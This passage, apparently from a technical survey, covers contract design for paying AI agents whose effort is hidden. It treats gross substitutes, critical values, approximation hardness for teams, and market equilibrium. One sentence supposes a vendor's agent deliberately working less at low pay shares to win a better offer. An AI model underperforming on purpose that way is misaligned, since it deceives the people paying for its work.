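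This still differs from paying on the final result. For two agents with the same possible actions, each of which either succeeds or fails, Kambhampati finds that the best contract that treats them alike pays an agent nothing if it fails, and pays a successful agent more if the other also succeeds. A share of the final result would pay a bug-fixer whose own fix failed, as long as the other agent's fix worked. Contracts that pay only a share of the team's total output are optimal for Dai and Toikka's principal, but not in Kambhampati's setting. He also assumes that the principal's revenue is the sum of the agents' outputs, which doesn't fit two fixes for one bug. His result better supports adding a team bonus to component scores.

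Some firms base part of pay on group results for people who work alone. Kambhampati cites a 2003 study by Rees, Zax and Herries of 3,795 salespeople at one company. For 3,287 of them, performance pay was based 70% on individual sales and 30% on group sales. The company may have had other reasons for this, such as peer pressure, and the study could not rule out that peer pressure affected how the salespeople worked.

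A principal that cannot count on its agents to reach the best equilibrium may want to limit bonuses based on the team's result. Camboni and Porcellacchia (2022), in *Monitoring Team Members*, consider a firm whose workers complement one another and which can measure both individual and team performance. Using both measures would keep the workers' rents as low as possible, but a team bonus leaves each worker unsure how hard the others will work. The firm typically does better to pay some workers on their individual performance alone, even though this ignores useful information.

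## Gross substitutes and the single agent with many actions

A developer that has decided to pay a share of the final result still has to find the best share. In *Combinatorial Contracts*, Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2021) proved that a computer can find it quickly if the reward function satisfies the gross substitutes condition. Their theorem covers a single agent that can take several actions, and the principal pays it a single share α of the result. There are no teammates to free-ride on and no component scores.

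Suppose the developer hires only the coder. The coder has n possible actions, such as rereading the specification, drafting the code with a small or a large language model, running an automatic checker, or writing tests. Action i costs the coder cᵢ. If the coder takes the actions in a set S, its total cost is c(S) and the project succeeds with probability f(S). (In earlier sections S was a set of agents.) Success is worth 1, so the coder expects αf(S) − c(S) and the developer expects (1 − α)f(S). Assume that if two sets are equally good for the coder, it takes the one the developer prefers.

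As with teams, a fixed share is enough when the project can only succeed or fail. With more than two possible outcomes, another payment rule may do better. But Dütting and colleagues show that a fixed share is still best if the developer knows only the average reward from each set of actions and judges a contract by the profit it guarantees.

The developer chooses only one number, but for any value of that number it has to predict which of 2ⁿ sets the coder will pick.

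### The agent as a shopper

Dividing the coder's expected payoff by α doesn't change which set is best for it, and gives

f(S) − Σ cᵢ/α,

where the sum runs over the actions in S. This is also the payoff of a shopper who values a basket of goods S at f(S) and has to pay cᵢ/α for item i. Raising the coder's share is like holding a sale with the same percentage off everything. If α goes from 0.25 to 0.5, every price halves.

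Economists and computer scientists studying auctions of many items at once already knew a condition under which it is easy to work out what such a shopper will buy.

### What gross substitutes means

Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford introduced the gross substitutes condition in 1982, in a paper on matching workers to jobs. Write D(p) for the collection of baskets that are best for the shopper at prices p. Then f satisfies *gross substitutes* if, for any prices p and q with q at least as high as p for every item, and any basket S in D(p), there is a basket T in D(q) with

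T ⊇ {i ∈ S : qᵢ = pᵢ}.

Under the gross substitutes condition, raising the prices of some items never makes a shopper drop an item whose price stayed the same. If coffee gets more expensive, a shopper might switch to tea, but won't put back tea already in the basket. A shopper who buys milk only to put in coffee violates the condition, because a rise in the price of coffee can make that shopper drop the milk.

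Additive functions satisfy the condition because the shopper decides on each item separately. *Unit-demand* functions, where a basket is worth only as much as its best item, also satisfy it. A coder that drafts the same patch several times and submits the best draft has roughly this kind of reward function. *Matroid rank functions*, a broader family, count the items in a set that are not redundant under certain rules. One such rule sorts actions into categories and counts only up to a fixed number from each, so a third code review adds nothing if the limit is two.

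Every gross substitutes function is submodular, meaning that an action adds less when the agent is already doing more. Dütting and colleagues give an example showing that the converse is false. Actions 1 and 2 each give a 0.3 chance of success, and together they give 0.5. Action 3 gives 0.6, and adding the others doesn't raise it. Actions 1 and 2 could be quick checks, and action 3 a thorough check that makes them pointless. Actions 1 and 2 cost 0.1 each, and action 3 costs 0.3.

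At α = 1 the prices equal the costs. The two quick checks together are worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 to the shopper, and so is the thorough check, at 0.6 − 0.3. If the price of action 1 rises to 0.15, the quick checks together are worth only 0.25, so the shopper buys the thorough check instead and drops action 2, even though its price hasn't changed. Actions 1 and 2 have diminishing returns, but they can compete with action 3 only as a pair.

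There is also a test that doesn't involve prices. Feldman defines gross substitutes functions as submodular functions that satisfy a condition on every three items i, j and k and every set S that contains none of them:

f(i | S) + f({j, k} | S) ≤ max( f(j | S) + f({i, k} | S), f(k | S) + f({i, j} | S) ).

Three items can be split into a single item and a pair in three ways. The condition requires at least two of these splits to tie for the highest total. In the example with the checks, splitting off action 3 gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, while both other splits give 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so the function fails the condition.

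### Only critical values can be optimal

For a fixed set of actions, the coder's expected payoff αf(S) − c(S) is a straight line in α. The line starts at −c(S) and has slope f(S). The coder always picks the highest line, so as α rises it moves to steeper and steeper lines, which means sets with a higher chance of success and a higher cost. A *critical value* is a share at which it moves from one line to another. If it moves from S′ to S, the two lines cross there, so

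α = (c(S) − c(S′)) / (f(S) − f(S′)).

The coder's behaviour doesn't change between two adjacent critical values, so a larger share only costs the developer money. The best share is therefore a critical value, or zero if no share is worth paying.

For example, suppose the coder can draft a patch with a small model (action a) or a large one (action b). The small model succeeds with probability 0.4 and costs 0.08, and the large one succeeds with probability 0.7 and costs 0.26. Using both is no better than using the large one alone, so the value of f for both actions together is the larger of their two probabilities, which makes f a unit-demand function.

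The coder starts to work at α = 0.2, where its expected payment of 0.4α covers the small model's cost of 0.08. It switches to the large model at α = 0.6, where the extra expected payment of 0.3α covers the extra cost of 0.18. The developer's profit is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 at the lower share and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 at the higher one, so the developer should pay a share of 0.2 and accept the small model's work.

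If the developer could see which model the coder used and reimburse its cost, it would ask for the large one and keep 0.7 − 0.26 = 0.44. Hidden effort therefore lowers the developer's payoff by 0.12 even under the best contract, and finding that contract quickly doesn't reduce the loss.

### Why there are so few critical values

The proof for gross substitutes consists of a quick way to predict what the coder will do at a given share and a limit on how often its choice can change.

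The prediction comes from a *greedy* procedure. It starts with no actions and repeatedly adds the one with the highest net gain, αf(i | S) − cᵢ, recalculating the gains each time, until every remaining gain is negative. If two actions tie, it adds the costlier one. This rule and the inclusion of zero-gain actions match the assumption that ties are broken in the developer's favor. The procedure takes at most n rounds, with at most n comparisons in each. It finds the best set of actions for all possible prices exactly when f satisfies gross substitutes, so this property can serve as a definition of the condition.

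Suppose the coder's choice changes at some share α, and assume for the moment that the greedy procedure has only one tie there. If the tie is between taking an action and stopping, that action's net gain is zero at α and negative just below it, so just below α the coder drops that action and keeps the rest.

Otherwise the tie is between a costlier action and a cheaper one. Just below α, every price is higher by the same small proportion, so the costlier action's price rises by more and the coder prefers the cheaper one. If, starting from α, only the costlier action's price rises by a tiny amount, the coder takes the cheaper action, as it does just below α. By gross substitutes it also keeps everything else, because no other price has changed. If the cheaper action's price then rises by the same amount, the tie is restored and the coder returns to its original set, again without dropping anything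 whose price stayed the same. The sets just below α and at α can therefore differ only in the two tied actions.

So as α rises past a critical value, either one action enters the set or a costlier action replaces a cheaper one.

Dütting and colleagues turn this into a bound by ranking the actions from 1 for the cheapest to n for the costliest and adding up the ranks of the actions the coder takes. Each change raises this sum by at least 1. The sum can never exceed 1 + 2 + … + n, so there are at most

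n(n + 1)/2

critical values. With 30 actions that is 465, compared with more than a billion possible sets.

The bound also holds if several ties occur at once, because a small enough random change to the costs separates the ties with probability 1 and never reduces the number of critical values.

Feldman gives an example with three actions in which the changes are less orderly than one might expect. Action 1 alone gives a 0.25 chance of success, action 2 alone gives 0.5, and the two together give 0.55. Action 3 adds 0.25 to the chance of success whatever else the agent does. The costs of actions 1, 2 and 3 are 0.0125, 0.0375 and 0.125, respectively.

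| Share α | Actions taken | Chance of success | Principal's profit | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2375 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1 and 2 | 0.55 | 0.4125 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 1, 2 and 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 6 |

Action 1 enters, leaves when action 2 replaces it, and comes back later. This gives four critical values for three actions, whereas an additive function has at most one per action. The best share is 0.10. For larger n, the number of critical values grows in proportion to n² for some gross substitutes functions, so the bound cannot be improved much.

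This argument fails in the example with the checks. As α rises, the coder first takes one quick check, then both, and at α = 1 it replaces both with the thorough one. The quick checks have ranks 1 and 2 and the thorough one has rank 3, so the sum of ranks stays at 3 instead of rising. Without gross substitutes, such swaps can happen repeatedly.

To find the critical values, Dütting, Feldman and Gal Tzur (2023), in *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes*, use a method that works for any f and had already appeared in other fields. It starts by computing the agent's choice at two shares. If the choices are the same, there is no critical value between the two shares. If they differ, the method finds the share at which both choices would give the agent the same payoff, and computes the agent's choice there. Either this share is the only critical value in the interval, or there are critical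 values on both sides of it and the method repeats on each side. The running time is proportional to the number of critical values.

All of this assumes that the developer can look up f(S) for any set of actions S. It might estimate these values by running its own copy of an agent with different actions switched on, but an outside vendor has little reason to help it do so. Feldman also describes a setting where the developer doesn't know the agent's costs and abilities, and learns what share to offer from a sample of similar agents. The required sample size depends on the logarithm of the number of critical values, so having few of them reduces the sample needed too.

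### Where diminishing returns are not enough

There is probably no fast method for finding the best contract for submodular functions in general. Dütting and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard even for *budget-additive* functions, where each action adds a fixed amount to the chance of success until the total reaches a cap. Such caps seem common in practice. For example, extra testing can't raise a release's chance of success beyond the limit set by the customer's hardware.

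The proof uses an old puzzle about whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. For example, the numbers could be 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8. Each number becomes an action that adds that amount to f, the target becomes the cap, and the costs are proportional to the numbers. (Dividing everything by the target turns f into a probability.) At the lowest share that gets the agent to act, it is indifferent among all the sets of actions that stay within the cap, so it takes the one with the highest total. In this example it can reach 8 with 3 and 5, and that lowest share is the best contract.

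If the target is 7, no combination works. At the lowest share the agent stops at 6, and the developer does better by doubling the share, which makes the agent overshoot with 3 and 5. Anyone who can find the best contract can therefore solve the puzzle, which nobody knows how to do quickly for long lists of large numbers.

In this construction only two shares can be best, and the problem is hard because it requires predicting the agent's choice at each. This makes the result a little odd as a description of real agents, because the model assumes that the agent always finds its best set of actions. An agent that can't find that set will do something else, which the theory doesn't predict.

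With *coverage functions*, the number of critical values can also become very large. Each action covers certain items, as a test covers certain lines of code, and f is the total weight of the items that at least one action covers. Dütting and colleagues construct a coverage function for which the agent chooses each nonempty set of actions at some share, which gives 2ⁿ − 1 critical values. They add one action at a time, making each new action so valuable and so costly that, as the share rises, the agent goes through every nonempty set of the existing actions before choosing the new one. The agent then switches to the new action alone and goes through the same sequence again, this time combining each set with the new action. With ten actions there are 1,023 critical values, compared with at most 55 under gross substitutes.

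According to Feldman, later work showed that for submodular functions, no method can efficiently find the best contract in general, whether or not it checks every critical value. Even a developer that could learn what the agent would do at any prices, without computing it, might need exponentially many such answers to find the exact best contract. If the developer can only look up values of f, it is NP-hard even to guarantee it any fixed fraction of the best profit.

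### Settling for nearly the best contract

A developer that can predict the agent's choices, though, can get very close to the best contract whatever the shape of f. If it is willing to lose 5% of the best possible profit, it needs to try only the contracts under which it keeps 0.95 of the project's value, 0.95² of it, 0.95³, and so on. Rounding the developer's fraction under the best contract down to the next number on this list reduces that fraction by at most 5%. The agent's share can only go up, so the chance of success can't fall.

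Dütting and colleagues show that this takes at most 271 contracts if all the probabilities and costs are multiples of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Feldman cites a later scheme that doesn't depend on how precisely the numbers are given. It comes within a fraction ε of the best profit using a number of queries that grows as n²/ε.

The developer might not need to know f. With one agent there is only one share to vary, so if the work repeats often enough, the developer could offer each share for a while and record how often the project succeeds. This would be slow and noisy, and a vendor that understood what was happening might deliberately work less at low shares to get a better offer. Still, this option makes gross substitutes seem less essential for a single agent than the theorem suggests. The condition adds an exact answer and a way to predict the agent's choices from f without running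 the agent.

### Complements and mixtures

Gross substitutes isn't necessary for an exact answer either. *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* gives a fast method for *supermodular* functions, where each action adds more when the agent is already doing more. This case is simpler in one respect, because the agent never drops an action as its share rises. The higher share makes each action it already takes worth at least as much, and any new actions only make those more useful, so there are at most n critical values. The method predicts the agent's choice using a known algorithm for minimising submodular functions.

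The same paper has an intermediate case, in which the agent pairs tasks with resources and the reward is the total value of the best pairing. Predicting the agent's choice is easy, but the number of critical values can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of actions. The paper leaves open whether another method would work. If a pairing's cost depends only on the resource, as when an agent pays the same for each call to a given model regardless of the task, the problem reduces to gross substitutes and becomes easy.

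*Ultra Efficient Contracts* (Feldman and Yashin, 2025) extends the method to *ultra* functions, which allow some complements alongside substitutes. For these functions, the greedy procedure must keep adding actions even when each remaining one would lose money. Suppose a repair and a test are worthless separately but give a 0.8 chance of success together, and each costs 0.1. At α = 0.5, either one alone loses 0.1, so the ordinary procedure stops without choosing any action. If it continues, it adds both, which gains 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. A function is ultra if, at any prices, the first i actions this procedure adds always form the best set of size i. The agent then chooses the best of these sets, or no action.

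Ultra functions also have at most n(n + 1)/2 critical values. A function is gross substitutes exactly when it is both ultra and submodular. Feldman and Yashin also allow an extra cost that depends only on how many actions the agent takes, such as the cost of the tokens it uses to keep track of a longer plan.

*Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types* (Baldwin, Dütting and colleagues, 2026) gives the widest class so far, called *All Substitutes and Complements*, which contains all gross substitutes, supermodular and ultra functions. As α changes, the prices cᵢ/α move along a straight line, and each critical value is a point where this line crosses into a region where the shopper wants a different basket. In this class, a crossing can swap one action for another, or add or remove any number of actions together. The agent's total cost rises with α, so the sum of ranks still goes up at every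 crossing, and the old bound on the number of critical values applies.

A fast method needs both a limit on the number of critical values and a fast way to predict the agent's choice, which may still be hard for some functions in this class. Baldwin and colleagues solve the prediction problem for parts of the class. One part consists of functions whose actions fall into two groups, with substitutes inside each group and complements across them. A coder with several ways to write a patch and several ways to test it could fit this description. The algorithm starts with prices so high that the agent does nothing and changes them one at a time. After each change, it only has to compare the current set of actions with a short list of neighbouring sets.

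Baldwin and colleagues conjecture that, under mild assumptions, no broader class keeps the number of critical values polynomial. If they are right, handling broader classes will take a different approach, and none was known as of November 2026. In *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026) describe critical values as the only known method for computing exact best contracts with one agent. They also show that gross substitutes no longer makes the problem easy with two agents who each choose among several actions.

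## Whether gross substitutes keep the problem easy for a team

A developer that pays a single agent sets one number, and the hard part is predicting which actions the agent will take. When several agents decide for themselves and each receives its own share of the final result, the developer sets one number per agent. If each agent can only work or shirk, its behaviour is easy to predict, and the hard part is choosing which agents should work. *Multi-Agent Contracts* shows that the smallest shares derived earlier get any team to work, unless some member's effort costs something and adds nothing. But n agents can form 2ⁿ teams, and the developer no longer has the short list of candidates that gross substitutes gives when there is a single agent.

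### Why additive teams are already hard

*Multi-Agent Contracts* proves that finding the best contract for a team is NP-hard even when contributions are additive, which is the easiest case with a single agent.

Suppose three agents add 3/16, 5/16 and 6/16 to the chance of success, and each agent's cost is the square of what it adds. (The choice of costs comes from a related proof by Feldman and colleagues in *Settling the Complexity Landscape*.) Dividing cost by contribution, each agent needs a share equal to what it adds. If a team adds x in total, the developer's profit is

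(1 − x)x = 1/4 − (x − 1/2)².

The best team is therefore the one whose total comes closest to 1/2. Here the first two agents have a total of exactly 1/2. This is the number puzzle from the previous section, with 3, 5 and 6 as the numbers and 8 as the target.

But a near miss lowers the profit only slightly. The first and third agents together add 9/16 and give the developer a profit of 0.246 instead of 0.25. Most results about teams therefore concern how close a fast algorithm can get to the best profit.

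A *constant-factor approximation* guarantees a fixed fraction of the best profit, such as a third, however many agents there are. A *polynomial-time approximation scheme*, or PTAS, gets as close to the best profit as the user likes. For any fixed error ε, its running time is polynomial in the number of agents n, but it may grow like n^(1/ε), which is n¹⁰⁰ at an error of 1%. With an *efficient* PTAS, or EPTAS, a smaller error can still greatly increase the running time but doesn't raise the power of n. A *fully polynomial-time approximation scheme*, or FPTAS, is stronger still because its running time is polynomial in 1/ε too. If a problem has a constant-factor approximation but no PTAS, there is some fraction below 1 that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee.

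Additive teams have an FPTAS.

### Pricing agents by the square root of their cost

For submodular f, *Multi-Agent Contracts* gives a constant-factor approximation. The algorithm sets a price for each agent and finds the team the developer would buy at those prices, which are chosen to favour a team that needs only small shares.

Write m for what an agent with cost c adds to the rest of its team S, so that it needs a share of c/m. Suppose every member satisfies

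m ≥ √(2c · f(S)).

Then c is at most m²/(2f(S)), and the agent's share is at most m/(2f(S)). With diminishing returns, the members' marginal contributions add up to at most f(S). The shares therefore add up to at most 1/2, and the developer keeps at least half of f(S). So it is enough to find a valuable team in which each agent's marginal contribution is large compared with the square root of its cost.

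The algorithm tries a range of guesses y for the success probability of the best team. For each guess, it gives every agent a price of ½√(cy), where c is the agent's cost, so an agent that costs a hundred times as much as another has a price only ten times as high. It then looks for the team T with the highest value of f(T) minus the total price of its agents.

If the guess is right, the earlier limit on teams of substitutes, Σ √cᵢ ≤ √f(S), implies that the total price of the best team is at most y/2. Buying the best team would therefore leave the shopper with at least y/2, so T must be worth at least that much. Each member of T also adds at least its price, or the shopper would have left it out.

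T may still be too valuable. The condition above has f(S) on the right-hand side, so it is harder to meet for a team with a higher chance of success. The algorithm therefore removes agents until the value is low enough. With diminishing returns, removing an agent never reduces what the remaining agents add. Finally, the algorithm compares the result with the best single agent, in case that agent is worth more than all the others together.

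The original analysis guaranteed only 1/258 of the best profit. In *Settling the Complexity Landscape*, Feldman and colleagues raised the guarantee to about 30%, partly by also guessing the total payment. If the algorithm can look up values of f but not what the shopper would buy, the guarantee is about 16%.

There is no PTAS for submodular f. The proof in *Multi-Agent Contracts* uses a hidden group of agents who are no more productive than the others but whose work overlaps less, so they need smaller shares. An algorithm would have to find at least half of this group to guarantee more than about 97% of the best profit, and that takes exponentially many queries to f.

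### Gross substitutes with agents who work or shirk

Every gross substitutes function is submodular, so the 30% guarantee carries over. Whether the extra structure also allows a PTAS was an open question until September 2026, when *Settling the Complexity Landscape* proved that it does not, unless P = NP. (That would mean that problems like the number puzzle have fast solutions after all.)

The proof works even for *OXS functions*, a subclass of gross substitutes. Each agent can fill one of several slots, its value depends on the slot, and f is the value of the best assignment. Computing f is easy, but an agent's marginal contribution can depend on the whole assignment. Suppose a specialist is worth 3 in slot A, and a generalist is worth 2 in slot A or 1 in slot B. Together they are worth 4. If the specialist leaves, the generalist moves to slot A and the total falls to 2, so the specialist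 adds only 2. If the generalist couldn't fill slot A, the specialist would add 3, and the share it needs would be a third smaller.

In a bigger team, one departure can set off a chain of moves. Feldman and colleagues use this to encode the well-known hard problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each choice of generalists represents a division, and the specialists cost the developer least when the division is best.

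This rules out getting arbitrarily close to the best profit, but leaves largely open whether an algorithm can avoid larger errors. In the instances the proof constructs, every team that represents a division of the network earns the developer a profit within 0.1% of the best. So for agents who either work or shirk, there is a wide gap between the 30% of the best profit that an algorithm can guarantee and the nearly 100% that the proof does not rule out.

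Some gross substitutes functions allow much better guarantees. A *weighted matroid rank function* gives each agent a weight and values a team at the total weight of its best subset with no redundant members. The developer never needs to hire redundant agents, and without them each agent adds exactly its own weight, so its share doesn't depend on who else works. The problem has an EPTAS but in general no FPTAS, though there is one when the redundancy rule only limits how many agents count in each category.

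Ultra functions are as easy as gross substitutes with one agent, but much harder with a team. Any fraction of the best possible profit that a fast algorithm can guarantee shrinks at least exponentially with the number of agents. In the proof, a team's value depends only on its size, except that one hidden team of half the agents is worth slightly less than others of its size. An agent who joins this team therefore adds slightly more than usual and needs a slightly smaller share, and only then does the developer make a profit. With 30 agents there are about 155 million possible hidden teams, but the profit at stake is only about 0.14% of the project's value, so failing to find the hidden team would hardly matter.

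### Agents with several actions each

Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2024) combine the two models in *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, so that each agent chooses any set of its own actions and receives its own share. The combined problem is harder for two reasons. The developer can no longer induce every combination of actions, because an agent might prefer a different set whatever its share. And if one agent does less, another may do less in response, even when f has diminishing returns.

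Their example can be recast as a coder and a tester. The coder has a quick method that costs 0.1 and a careful one that costs 0.24. The tester has a check that costs almost nothing and raises the chance of success from 0.4375 to 0.5625 with the quick method, and from 0.75 to 1 with the careful one. At a share of 0.32, if the tester does the check, the coder expects 0.08 after costs from either method, so it is willing to use the careful one. If the tester stops, the coder expects nothing after costs from the careful method and 0.04 from the quick one. The coder therefore switches to the quick method, and the chance of success drops from 1 to 0.4375.

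Dütting and colleagues still find a constant-factor approximation for submodular f. They look for a plan in which no agent would gain by dropping some of its actions, then slightly more than double every agent's share. If an agent still leaves out planned work at double the share, that work must now add at most half of what it would have added in the plan. All the missing work together would then add at most half of the plan's value, so the agents already produce at least half. This holds in every equilibrium, so the developer doesn't need the agents to play the one it prefers.

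The algorithm needs to know what a shopper would buy at given prices. In *An Algorithm-to-Contract Framework without Demand Queries*, Doron-Arad, Shachnai and colleagues (2025) object to the common assumption that this information is available, because the shopper's problem can be NP-hard. For example, if an agent has to fit its tasks into a deadline, predicting its choice means solving the knapsack problem. The objection doesn't apply under gross substitutes, because the greedy procedure finds the shopper's choice from values of f alone.

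Gross substitutes doesn't allow a PTAS here either. *Equal-Pay Contracts* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2026) proves that guaranteeing even 70% of the best profit is NP-hard, including for unweighted matroid rank functions. The OXS proof rules out only guarantees much closer to 100%. The paper's main subject is contracts that give every paid agent the same share. The best such contract is easy to compute for additive f. For gross substitutes, the equal-share restriction reduces the developer's profit by at most a factor on the order of log n/log log n, which grows very slowly.

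That proof needs a growing number of agents, but Ezra and colleagues show that two can be enough. They extend the critical value to a *critical contract*, the smallest shares that support a given choice of actions by all the agents. To find the best contract this way, the developer needs a short list of critical contracts, a way to find them, and a way to pick the best equilibrium under each.

For unweighted matroid rank functions and a small, fixed number of agents, the list of candidate payment shares is short and the best equilibrium is easy to pick, so an exact answer is easy to compute. With weights, the list is still short, but picking the best equilibrium is hard enough to rule out a PTAS. For gross substitutes in general, Ezra and colleagues construct cases with two agents where guaranteeing 63/64 of the best profit takes exponentially many questions, even though the list is short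 and the algorithm is given the best equilibria. This is because paying one agent more can make the other drop some of its actions, so the best outcome may be achievable only at one exact pair of shares.

Since this result is about the number of questions asked about f, it would hold even if P = NP. But the best outcome in these cases also depends on agents being exactly indifferent between two choices. A developer working from estimates could hardly expect to set the shares that precisely, so the profit the algorithm misses was unattainable in practice anyway.

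### A budget brings the difference back

Gross substitutes does matter if the developer can only give away a limited share of the project, for example because investors own the rest. *One Action Too Many* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) studies this limit when agents have several actions. For submodular f, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit, but if f is gross substitutes, a fast algorithm can do so using only values of f.

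With gross substitutes, an agent never does less because others do less. An agent is like a shopper who gets its colleagues' completed actions free and finds the ones they skip priced too high to buy. When a colleague stops working, the prices of that colleague's actions jump, but the prices of the agent's own actions stay the same. Under gross substitutes, a rise in some prices never makes a shopper drop goods whose prices haven't changed, so the agent keeps doing everything it was doing.

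The proof for submodular f relies on the opposite behaviour. One agent has a good action and a nearly worthless one, and all the others work or shirk. The developer can afford the good action only if exactly the right half of the other agents work too, and an algorithm has no quick way to find that half. A single agent with one extra action is enough to cause this. If all agents only work or shirk, submodular f still allows a constant-factor approximation under a budget.

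Without a budget, the results for many agents compare with the single-agent case as follows.

| Reward function | One agent, several actions | Many agents who work or shirk | Many agents, several actions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Exact | FPTAS | FPTAS |
| Weighted matroid rank | Exact | EPTAS, no FPTAS | Constant factor, no PTAS |
| Gross substitutes | Exact | Constant factor, no PTAS | Constant factor, no PTAS |
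| Submodular | NP-hard, but an FPTAS if the agent's choices are predictable | Constant factor, no PTAS | Constant factor, no PTAS |
| Ultra | Exact | No useful guarantee | No useful guarantee |

### How much the hardness matters

Hardness results describe what happens as teams grow, and many teams are small. With ten agents who each work or shirk, there are 1,024 possible teams, which a computer can compare instantly. With 25 there are about 34 million, which is still manageable. With 50 there are about 10¹⁵, but AI agents are often copies of one another. If copies are interchangeable, all that matters is how many of each model work. Fifty agents made up of ten copies each of five models then give only 11⁵, or about 161,000, teams to compare.

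The real bottleneck is learning f, because the developer has to estimate f(S) for each team by running the project many times.

Each of the two bug-fixers succeeds half the time at a cost of 0.2. If the developer runs one fixer 100 times and both together 100 times, its estimate of what the second fixer adds will typically be off by about 0.07. The true value is 0.25, so the correct share is 0.8, but errors of that size could put the developer's figure anywhere between about 0.6 and 1.1. If the share is too low, the agent won't work. Reducing the typical error to 0.01 would take more than 4,000 runs per team, or over four million runs in total to test every team that can be formed from ten agents.

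The developer also has to know that the agents in a test run are really working. Switching an agent off doesn't show what happens when it shirks, because a shirking coder still hands in code, and careless code may be worse than none.

Structure in f is useful mainly for saving measurements. If contributions are additive, ten estimates replace 1,023. Gross substitutes can save measurements too, but it is hard to confirm from data. Submodularity only requires certain differences to be at least as large as others, so small errors often don't affect whether the estimates satisfy it. Gross substitutes also requires exact ties, as in the three-item test from the previous section, and noisy estimates will almost never tie, even if the true values do. A developer would have to infer the condition from how the project works, for instance from the fact that each agent fills one slot.

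### One paid party or many

A pipeline of ten programs is one agent in the economic sense if a single party chooses the effort, bears its cost and receives the payment. For example, if one provider runs both the coder and the tester and receives a single share of the result, the pipeline's steps are that provider's actions. Dütting and colleagues' model then has only one agent, and the single-agent theorem applies if f satisfies gross substitutes.

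Two contracts with the same company don't change this. If the company gets a share of 0.4 for its coder and 0.4 for its tester, it receives 0.8 of the result whichever program improved it, so it chooses the effort of both as if it had one contract for 0.8. Two companies with separate contracts are two agents even if both run the same underlying model.

How the actions are divided among agents affects the developer's profit as well as the computation. In an example from *Equal-Pay Contracts*, two agents own two actions each, and each action adds 0.25 to the chance of success and costs about 0.125. A share of 0.5 gets both actions from one agent and leaves the developer with 0.25. Getting one action from each agent would take a share of nearly 0.5 per agent, which leaves the developer almost nothing. If a single provider owned all four actions, a share just over 0.5 would get all of them, and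 the developer would keep almost 0.5.

The saving arises because one share rewards everything the provider does. A provider in charge of both bug fixes would make both for a total share of 0.8, compared with 0.8 each for two separate agents. (The developer would still earn more by paying for only one fix.)

A single provider can also be more expensive, because it can replace costly work with cheaper work. In the previous section's example of a coder with a small and a large language model, the developer did best by accepting the small model's work, which earned it 0.32. Suppose instead that two vendors offer one model each. The developer can then hire just the vendor with the large model, whose only alternative is to do nothing. A share of 0.26/0.7, or about 0.37, is enough to get that vendor to do the work, and the developer keeps 0.44, as much as if it could observe effort.

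Buying from one provider therefore simplifies the computation but not necessarily the incentives. Even the computation is simpler only if the provider controls the whole pipeline. If the provider buys the tester's work from another company, it has its own hidden-effort problem with that company. It must then pay more than the cost of the effort to get careful tests, so the developer's model of the provider's costs no longer holds.

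## Whether gross substitutes make separate payments sufficient

Gross substitutes does not make separate payments sufficient. The theorems in the last two sections concern shares of the final result and how fast a developer can find good shares. They don't involve component scores. The smallest component payment that gets an agent to work is c/(p − q), where c is the agent's cost and p and q are its chances of passing with and without effort. Gross substitutes is a condition on the reward function f, which doesn't appear in that formula.

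Suppose two coders write separate plug-ins. Their contributions are additive, so f satisfies gross substitutes. But if the developer only checks whether the code compiles, and careless code compiles as often as careful code, then p equals q and no bonus will get either coder to work. Now suppose a coder and a tester are complements because the developer won't release any change without a test. This violates gross substitutes, but if each agent's own score responds to its effort, a large enough bonus makes working its best choice whatever the other does.

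The idea that gross substitutes should help comes from the theory of markets, where it does make separate prices sufficient.

### Prices that clear a market

*Job Matching, Coalition Formation, and Gross Substitutes* (Kelso and Crawford, 1982) proves that a market in which firms compete for workers has a stable equilibrium if each firm regards all workers as gross substitutes. Salaries adjust much as in an auction. Each firm starts with low offers to the workers it wants, and each worker holds the best offer and rejects the others. A firm that still wants a worker who rejected it has to offer more. Under gross substitutes, a firm that has to raise one salary still wants the workers whose salaries haven't changed, so it never wants to withdraw an offer that a worker is holding. Salaries rise until no firm wants to make another offer.

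Gul and Stacchetti (1999), in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes*, apply the gross substitutes condition to a market for goods. A *Walrasian equilibrium* is a set of item prices and a division of the items among the buyers. Each buyer gets a basket that is best for it at those prices, and any unsold item has a price of zero. An equilibrium exists if every buyer's valuation satisfies gross substitutes and extra items never lower a basket's value.

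The equilibrium also divides the items among the buyers in a way that maximizes their total value. Under any other division, no buyer would prefer its new basket at the same prices. The buyers also wouldn't pay more in total, because the equilibrium already sells every item with a positive price. A basket's value to a buyer is its price plus the buyer's gain after paying, so the total value can't be higher either.

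When agents are complements, there may be no set of separate prices that leads developers to hire them efficiently. Suppose a coder and a tester are for hire and their time costs them nothing. The pair is worth 3 to one developer, but either agent alone is worth nothing to it. A second developer needs only one agent, and either is worth 2 to it. The pair should go to the first developer, where it creates the most value. But the second developer will want to hire an agent unless each is priced at 2 or more, and the first developer won't pay 4 for a pair worth 3.

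Gul and Stacchetti also argued the converse, that any buyer whose preferences violate gross substitutes can be placed in a market that then has no equilibrium. *On the Maximal Domain Theorem* (Yang, 2015) points out a flaw in their proof. The flaw does not affect the existence of equilibrium under gross substitutes, which follows from Kelso and Crawford's theorem.

Dütting and colleagues compare contracts for services with auctions for goods and find that the gross substitutes condition is important for computation in both. This finding does not by itself show that a developer whose agents are gross substitutes can post a price for each agent's work and leave the rest to the agents.

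### A price only buys what the buyer can see

Kelso and Crawford assume perfect information, so a firm that pays a salary knows what it is getting. A developer that could see effort could likewise pay each agent its cost. If it had no rivals, it wouldn't need gross substitutes, because at prices equal to the agents' costs it would prefer the team with the highest surplus, whatever the shape of f. Gross substitutes matters for the existence of equilibrium because several buyers want the same items.

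When effort is hidden, an agent's pay has to depend on something its effort changes, such as the final result or its own score.

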